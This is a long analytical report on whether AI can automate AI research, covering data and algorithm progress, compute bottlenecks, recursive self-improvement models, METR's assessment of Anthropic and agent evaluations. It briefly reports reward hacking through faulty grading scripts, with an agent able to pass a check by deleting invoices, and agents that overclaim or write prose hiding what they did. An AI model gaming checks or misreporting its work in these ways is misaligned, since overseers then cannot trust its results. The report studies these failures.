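He also thinks researchers miss simple ideas for years. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that somebody could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017, since many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to make training more parallel. Pachocki also thinks the field has long overlooked simple insights, and he considers it conceivable that pre-training will see many fundamental advances in quick succession as early as 2027.

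Automated research differs from mathematics in the cost of checking a result. Lean can check a finished proof conclusively on ordinary computers, but testing a training method requires training a model with it. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, spent somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and 100,000 dollars on computing for one study that compared old and new training recipes, though no run used more than $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations would be a million times as large.

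Companies therefore test ideas on small models and extrapolate. This works often enough to be indispensable, but two of the most important findings about language models were hard to make with small models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes both in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with model size, so small tests understate it. Developers also divided their computing power badly between model size and training data for years. They didn't correct this until 2022, partly because the mistake made little difference in small models and partly because exposing it took many huge training runs.

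An automated mathematician can make 130,000 attempts at a proof because a checker rejects the bad ones with almost no compute. An automated AI researcher with a budget for fifty large experiments has to choose the right fifty. Researchers call the judgement this takes "taste", and according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, many people in the field regard it as the main reason companies still need human researchers. Taste is harder to check than a proof, but it can be trained. Companies keep records of past experiments and could reward a model for predicting the results, much as Tong and colleagues trained one to predict citations.

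Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, distinguishes engineering from ideas. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to be superhuman within a few years at running training across many GPUs. This will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make models "dramatically different in nature." His distinction is useful but probably too sharp, because if engineers can test ten times as many unusual ideas, they are more likely to find a good one, even if their taste is no better.

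### Whether improvements generalise

The evidence on transfer in earlier sections concerns trained networks. A model that has practised in a simulated shop doesn't become much better at a search task. Patel's third premise is about learning algorithms, which have a much better record of transfer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, an algorithm that masters chess and Go equally well, although a network it has trained on chess is no good at Go. Developers also use the transformer, which began in translation, for sound and robot control. Patel adds that developers first worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and now use them in many subjects. A more distant example is the human brain, which evolved among hunters but can also learn string theory.

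These examples are partly selected. People remember the transformer because it turned out to be general, and they forget the tricks that raised one benchmark and did nothing elsewhere. But an automated researcher can also select for generality. Forethought proposes that it develop learning methods on code and mathematics, test them on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and antiquated government systems, and keep only those that work there. A method that passes such different tests would probably work on many real tasks too. This answers Sutton's remark that networks generalise when researchers adjust them until they do, because automated researchers could do the adjusting.

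But progress in pre-training also comes from data, and a better dataset isn't obviously general in the way a better algorithm is. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured how much each contributed. They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and calculated how much less computing power the newer recipes and datasets needed to reach the same score.

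| | Reduction in computing power, 2019 to 2025 | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Better recipes (architecture, optimiser and settings) | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both, measured together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Data improvements therefore saved more than three times as much as recipe improvements. The two gains would multiply to 44-fold if they were fully independent, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold, so either they overlap or the measurements are too noisy to combine. The study's models were also tiny, and small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Many architecture improvements matter mainly because they let developers train much larger models without the training breaking down.

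Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 24%. He checked his account against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He attributes that reduction roughly to a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and eightfold from data. Byrnes has never trained a language model and calls his figures quick guesses. But in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge, who has trained language models, also argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data.

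This evidence weakens the premise but does not refute it. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, scored lower on OLMES than models trained on the Reddit-derived collection from 2019. The study's explanation is that patents may not help a model answer multiple-choice questions about ordinary web text. An automated researcher that tuned a data filter to such a test might remove the patents, and the resulting model would score higher on the test but do worse on questions about patents. Gains from data can therefore be limited to what the test measures.

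Patel replies that most of the data progress came from better filters and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in any other subject. Ryan Greenblatt similarly argued about the study that automated researchers could train on different data and see which model does best. This is convincing for filtering, but nearly all the newer collections in the study are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed collection cannot keep producing improvements forever. Forethought expects progress to slow, but not end, when models reach the quality of the best human examples, because they must then construct better examples instead of finding them.

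### Continual learning as a test case

Suppose an automated researcher discovers a way for a model to learn from each day's work by updating its weights, without damaging what it already knows. This discovery would remove one of the most serious limits on current models. Patel's fourth premise concerns whether anyone would notice it.

A law firm might choose between two models. The ordinary model has a loss of 0.76 on the firm's documents, which stays the same because its weights never change. The new model, whose weights keep updating, starts at 0.80 because its learning method makes pre-training slightly less efficient, but it reaches 0.60 after a month at the firm. A standard test ranks the ordinary model higher because it measures both models before they start work there. ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show the new model's improvement either if each game starts a new session and the updates happen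 overnight.

The fix is easy once somebody has thought of it. The evaluator feeds each model a month of documents in order, then measures its loss on the last day with the earlier documents removed from the context window. For games, the evaluator could test whether the hundredth game takes less practice than the first. So continual learning doesn't need a separate measure for every profession, and this example doesn't refute Patel's argument. Part of Wu's objection still holds, because researchers relying on an existing leaderboard would have rejected the discovery, and a researcher had to know what to look for before the measure existed.

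A learning method that is poor at everything until it has been much improved would be harder to notice. Byrnes expects that a new kind of AI will eventually replace language models. He thinks its abilities won't come from training data, and that it will need very little computing power to go from a random starting point to general intelligence. If he is right, improvements to filters, architectures and reinforcement learning environments may contribute little to it. An early version that had learned to act sensibly in a simple world, but had learned nothing from text, would score close to zero on every benchmark for language models.

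If Byrnes is right, the eventual change could still be faster. He thinks machine-learning researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start working on a particular task, and he reads the modest algorithmic gains since the transformer as weak support for this. A successor that needed little data or computing power would be quick to test and improve once somebody found its basic idea. His argument therefore undermines both the hope that steady progress on present measures leads to general intelligence and the hope that limited hardware will slow the transition.

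More efficient learning is certainly possible, since people do it. Forethought lists several routes to it, including better in-context learning, training on synthetic data and a massive parallel search for new approaches. It also describes an early obstacle to that search, which it calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and programs that people wrote, but a newly invented method would have no such literature. Because models learn poorly from a few documents, an automated researcher might be worse at using its own discovery than at using the older technique. It could write millions of examples to teach its successors, but this would take time and computing power.

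Even a very efficient learner needs experience of the work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. The bigger obstacle is whether companies would share this data, since their private knowledge often protects them from competitors. Forethought expects exclusive arrangements to solve most of this problem, and guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion in research progress. It is more cautious about the earlier stage of automating AI research itself. If skill from reinforcement learning transfers poorly, companies may have to build training data for most parts of that research, which could significantly delay the automation that is supposed to overcome poor transfer.

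### The feedback loop with a fixed stock of computers

Patel's timetable depends on AI research speeding itself up. Better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same computers, which then find even better algorithms. People call this loop software-only because it doesn't require new chips. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

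Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the rate of improvement with a formula that economists also use for other kinds of research:

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot A$ is how fast it rises, $\theta$ is a constant and $F$ is the amount of research effort. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects further progress, and $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so $F$ is proportional to $A$ and $\dot A$ is proportional to $A^{\phi+\lambda}$.

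If $\phi+\lambda$ is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though in reality some physical limit would intervene. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the loop slows down. Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this kind and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

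In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how close the loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured ability in units of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, and calculated that the loop would reach this threshold if one more unit made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain per unit at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, an estimate based partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They stress that the gain has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. They also warn that progress might accelerate on research benchmarks without AI improving as fast at broader economic tasks, contrary to Patel's last two premises.

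### What faster researchers would still have to wait for

Patel expects automated researchers to work around the clock at ten times human speed, doing about 50 times as much work per week as a person. Research itself would speed up by less than that, because much of it consists of waiting for computers.

Take a project that needs 100 days, of which 80 go to planning, programming and analysis and 20 to training runs. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The training runs still take 20, so the project takes 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times as fast:

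$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/100} \approx 4.8$$

With Patel's 50-fold figure, the project would be 4.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast researchers could only make it 5 times as fast. The share of time that training runs take up matters far more than how much the other work speeds up. If that share were only 1% of the original time, a 100-fold speed-up of the rest would make the project 50 times as fast.

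Some of the slow part may be work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI research for the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that still need a person. In the example, efficiency alone can never get past the factor of 5. Greater capability can if the last 20 days are human work, but it helps only indirectly if they are training runs. The paper's model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

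The example also assumes that the research plan stays the same. With plenty of cheap labour, a company could design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from small models. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily one input can replace another. The table shows how research effort changes if cognitive labour rises 100-fold while computing power stays the same. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula and gives the two inputs equal weight.

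| $\sigma$ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10-fold | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress. An explosion would then require $\phi$ to be greater than 1, but in that case human researchers alone could have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

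Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. The companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that labour and computing power look like good substitutes, with $\sigma$ at 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the companies' largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

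The two results imply opposite futures, and the data can't show which is right. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption sets the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, knows of no good estimate either, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Epoch AI leans towards a real bottleneck because labour and equipment complement each other in much of the economy.

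*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects to using this kind of formula at all, because it describes how labour and computing power combine within one period, whereas an explosion depends on how one period's results change the next. The objection is sound. If this year's discovery lets researchers get reliable results from models a thousandth of the normal size, next year they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same computers.

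A second kind of bottleneck is that some discoveries depend on larger models for much of their benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such discoveries may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Byrnes gives the example of a design that is ten times as advantageous in a 2025-sized model as in a 2018-sized one. Companies that adopted it in 2018 and then only built larger models would seem to have improved their algorithms tenfold, even though the algorithms had not changed. With a fixed stock of computers, this source of progress would largely disappear.

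Forethought, which otherwise expects an explosion, says this could plausibly prevent one. The condition for acceleration is equivalent to $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$. If progress would have been half as fast without larger training runs, $r$ is half as large as past trends suggest, so an estimate of 1.5 becomes 0.75. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many used far fewer, which suggests that recent progress hasn't depended only on ever-larger training runs. The disclosure doesn't show how much computing power went into the experiments behind those models.

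### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over this loop. Erdil told Patel in November 2026 that a software-only explosion would require better AI to keep using the same computers and roughly the same data more efficiently, over many orders of magnitude, and to bring perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20% (around 20% in Patel's introduction). Erdil doesn't claim to have shown that the loop will fail, and his caution is reasonable given that estimates of $\sigma$ range from about zero to 2.58.

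Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will take over the whole research process in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he is somewhat uncertain about that step. His group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The group's forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

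METR measured faster research while investment was also growing, which makes its finding weaker evidence for the loop. Anthropic has been adding computers and staff as well as better models, while the software-only argument assumes that only the models improve. METR's finding does support the claim that AI speeds up research on well-specified tasks, but Kokotajlo's forecast also requires that speed-up to keep growing after the easy gains are gone.

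The two men agree that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either would justify serious preparation. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. If AI also learns those games quickly, it will do very well on one of Patel's measures of general progress, even though Erdil would regard the year as ordinary.

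## How far AI research and environment building are automated

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Companies have begun to publish data on how much it already does, and outside researchers have tested whether agents can do research alone.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR had the best access of any outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

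METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

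The estimate of 1.9 also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, so an outsider looking only at released models would have seen less acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. The two accounts conflict only partly, because a company can spend more on staff and on compute for experiments as well as on training compute.

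Anthropic employees who use its strongest internal model report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right. If just over half of research time originally went to things AI does not speed up, such as waiting for training runs, and AI made the rest 12 times as fast, research as a whole would be 1.8 times as fast. The employees may also overestimate their gains, and METR found their answers hard to interpret.

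The amount of code a company writes is an even weaker guide. In a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter observed that a team that can produce code easily can test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Outsiders can check the benchmark trend but little else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve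 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the company's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already does. OpenAI's data give reason to doubt this, because its agents are much better at some kinds of research than at others.

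### What OpenAI's agents complete alone

OpenAI measures how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in November agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The next table gives the success rate for five kinds of work. The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

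| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI cannot rerun these tasks under controlled conditions, so it judges the results from records of ordinary work. Its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. The report excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, probably including many of the more open-ended ones, so the remaining tasks may be easier than typical research.

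Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) points out that researchers also changed what they delegated. The increase overstates the models' improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understates it if they handed over harder tasks as the models improved.

The agents look much weaker when the standard is 80% success. Naam calculates that they meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. The equivalent figure at Google is nine minutes. On METR's benchmark of software tasks, a model had reached 80% success on four-hour tasks by early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the same code may be up to ten times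 as fast. Naam estimates that the whole gap is more than thirtyfold, so the messiness of real work probably contributes too.

Even an unreliable agent can save a lot of time if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. If each check takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends just under two hours per task on average. If each check takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

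OpenAI's staff think the agents save time. In a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

OpenAI's overall progress does not show a similar jump. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. AI could be contributing more than that if progress would otherwise have slowed, but METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic does not seem to apply to the whole industry.

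### Research without supervision

The company figures mostly describe people working with AI. InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can make a discovery alone. The agent has to find a new training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper does (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent must not have seen the paper, and its technique may differ from the paper's.

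The first paper they chose introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), Hübotter and colleagues' method of using written feedback to learn more from each attempt. The agents' task in the test is therefore to ease one of the main limits of model-free reinforcement learning.

The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over ordinary training, although the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If ordinary training brought a model to 50% on a test and SDPO brought it to 60%, the best attempts would bring it to 51.5%. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI research, and warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

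The test sets a high standard because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and most research projects produce nothing comparable. A human team with the same budget might also have fallen short, and only a trial with human teams would show how far behind the agents are. The test also covers only one innovation, which is too few to support a general conclusion. Each paper stops being usable once its technique enters the training data of new models, so Epoch AI will need a steady supply of recent discoveries.

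*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by researchers from Princeton, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, introduces a broader test called a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent works on the main research question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. The team explains in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that earlier evaluations mostly used narrow tasks with verifiable results, whereas researchers often have to abandon a hypothesis or change their approach.

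The agents worked on questions from two papers. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to GPUs and the web. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the graders scored one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both rejections. The graders criticised the experimental design, unsupported conclusions and prose that hid what the agents had done.

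The agents did the more routine parts of the research well. They read the literature, set up computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But they struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and when to give one up. More money would probably not have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their budget. One also stopped seven hours before the deadline.

Another agent and outside review tools repeatedly reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly failed to fix the problems and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. A better verifier would therefore not have been enough, because the agents also needed to know how to revise in response to criticism.

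Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly. The team used Claude Opus 4.8 and, for an additional run, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, both of which are weaker than the newest models.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. Its researchers can choose the question, stop a hopeless experiment and recognise a good result, while agents do much of the work in between. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations show that agents still do poorly when no human makes these judgements. Anthropic also uses internal models that outsiders cannot test.

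### Building training environments

Making a task checkable and repeatable takes a lot of engineering. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to add the client's name to the file name of every invoice from June. A language model can write the instruction, create a folder of forty invoices, and write a script that checks the file names afterwards.

An automatic test catches many mistakes in such tasks. The grading script must fail the untouched folder, or an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing. It must also pass a reference solution, or a correct attempt might earn no reward. Software can discard or rewrite any task that fails either condition.

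But some faulty verifiers meet both conditions. If the script checks only that no June invoice still has its old name, it fails the untouched folder and passes the reference solution, but it also passes an agent that deletes the invoices.

Tencent's Hy Frontier Team describes a system for producing computer tasks in large numbers in *UI-Mate* (2026). It starts with instructions from four sources:

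- existing collections of everyday computer tasks, which come from real users' activity
- smaller tasks taken from attempts in which an agent failed or got stuck
- tasks that a model generates from real documents, spreadsheets, presentations and websites
- tasks that cover the functions listed in an application's specification

The system then prepares the applications and files, runs agents on the tasks and removes invalid attempts. It also records which abilities the tasks require, so that it can generate more tasks for abilities with few examples. Without this step, most tasks would be short jobs in a single application, which are easy to produce, and few would be long jobs that move information between applications or require an agent to recover from errors.

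Tencent trained Qwen3.6-27B with supervised learning on successful attempts, then with reinforcement learning using the automatic verifiers. On Tencent's own benchmark of 100 long office tasks in 41 applications, the model's success rate rose from 23.3% to 41.0%. Its average progress through a task rose from 52.4% to 76.9%, but it still failed to finish more than half of the tasks. These figures do not show how much the reinforcement learning contributed beyond the supervised training.

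Developers can make office tasks repeatable in environments like these by copying the whole computer with its programs and files. Websites such as online shops are harder to clone because much of their software runs on servers that outsiders cannot copy. A static copy of a shop's site cannot process orders. An AI can imitate the pages it sees, but it has to guess how the shop detects fraud or what happens when two customers order the last item.

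OpenAI's success rate of 29% suggests that building training environments, which Patel hopes AI will soon do for itself, is still far from automatic. OpenAI's tasks may be unusually hard, since an environment is useful to the company only if its strongest models can still learn from it. Failures that nobody notices are also harmful because they lead to reward hacking.

### Running experiments

Coding agents can already carry out a small training project from start to finish. In an example from NVIDIA, the agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, installed the training software on a computer with one GPU, which took 40 minutes to an hour. It then wrote an environment that draws stars of different colours for a model to count. Finally, it trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that can process images, and raised its accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%.

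NVIDIA presents this as a workflow for reinforcement learning research, but its prompt told the agent to use supervised fine-tuning. The prompt also set the goal and a five-hour limit. The agent had an existing environment to use as a template, and the correct counts needed no labeling because they came from the program that draws the stars. The example shows that an agent can save a researcher days of setup, but not that it can choose a skill worth training or that learning to count stars improves the model at anything else.

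Reinforcement learning can also improve the agent that runs the experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used it to train a three-billion-parameter model on Kaggle competitions, in which participants write programs that learn from data. The model beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they did not train on the tasks, by an average of 22% across 12 competitions.

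Yang and colleagues had to deal with some attempts taking much longer than others, which is rarely a problem in mathematics. Suppose a crude program runs in one minute and a better one in ten. If many copies of the agent work at once and training uses each result as it arrives, ten crude results arrive for every good one, and training pushes the model toward crude programs. They corrected this by giving more weight to actions that take longer.

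They also gave partial credit by having another language model add commands to each program that reported its progress. A program that crashed after training a model therefore received more reward than one that could not load the data. Partial credit provides more information than a pass/fail reward. However, this method relies on knowing the steps of a solution in advance, which is possible for Kaggle tasks but usually not for original research.

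Published research can provide rewards for longer experiments. The company inherent used reinforcement learning on long attempts to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent, to reproduce figures from papers without seeing the original figures and with limited time and computing power. Faraday used other coding agents as tools. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (inherent, 2026) describes 310 tasks from 100 papers. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including in scientific fields that its training did not cover.

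A model writes the rubric for each task, and a judge applies it. Hughes (2026) reports that the judge's scores contain little noise and agree with human assessments. But if the same judge also made the final comparison, Faraday had an advantage over its rivals, because only Faraday had learned to satisfy that judge.

Replication is good practice for research because papers leave out many details, which the agent has to work out by experiment. The result on new fields is also evidence against the strongest claims that skills do not transfer. But an agent replicating a paper starts with a question already known to be worth asking and to have an answer. The agents in the shadow evaluations did not know whether their hypotheses were worth pursuing, and one of their main weaknesses was deciding when to abandon a hypothesis.

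### Discovering learning rules

Automated search has already produced a better reinforcement learning algorithm without using a language model. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for the rule that updates an agent's network from its experience.

An agent in this system outputs a policy and a set of predictions, but nobody specifies what it should predict. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent updates both towards these targets. After several updates, the training program measures how much reward the agent earns and adjusts the meta-network so that its targets lead to more reward. Many agents learn in different games at once, so an update rule that helps in only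 one game has little influence on the meta-network.

The rule discovered from 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games, and it also beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search. This supports Patel's premise that improvements to learning algorithms are general. It also directly addresses the first premise of the sceptical argument, since a better rule lets an agent learn more from the same experience.

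The evidence comes from games, which software can restart without limit and which usually give rewards much more often than a month-long project does. Oh and colleagues also designed the space of possible rules and decided what counted as success. The search could find an unexpected rule within that space, but it could not come up with the idea of using written feedback in reinforcement learning, as SDPO does. The agents in InnovationEval could propose such an idea, and they did much worse.

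### Questions, judgement and data

People still supply most of the ideas that shape leading models. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited the agent with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

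Researchers in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, said that people still came up with all the main ideas for both models. An automated researcher would have to overcome the limits of this stage. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August was high-level planning. However, one pre-training researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at choosing ideas for long.

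Judging results also remains largely human work. OpenAI says people decide which results to pursue and whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Its researchers complain that agents lack taste and produce poor work that people must review closely before running a larger experiment. As agents run more experiments, people may have to spend more of their time on these reviews. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

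Real-world data are harder to obtain than code because much of the information is private or unrecorded. Tencent points out that routine office work depends on a user's templates, file names and habits, which people rarely mention in their instructions. A model can invent a realistic folder of invoices, but the folder does not reflect the habits of a particular accounting department.

One way to get this information is to record someone doing the work. Tencent's agent can follow such a demonstration and adapt it when the screen looks different. On 33 of the office tasks, a single demonstration raised the success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. But each demonstration came from an agent that had already completed the same task. If no agent has completed a procedure yet, an employee would have to record it, and the employer would have to agree to share the recording.
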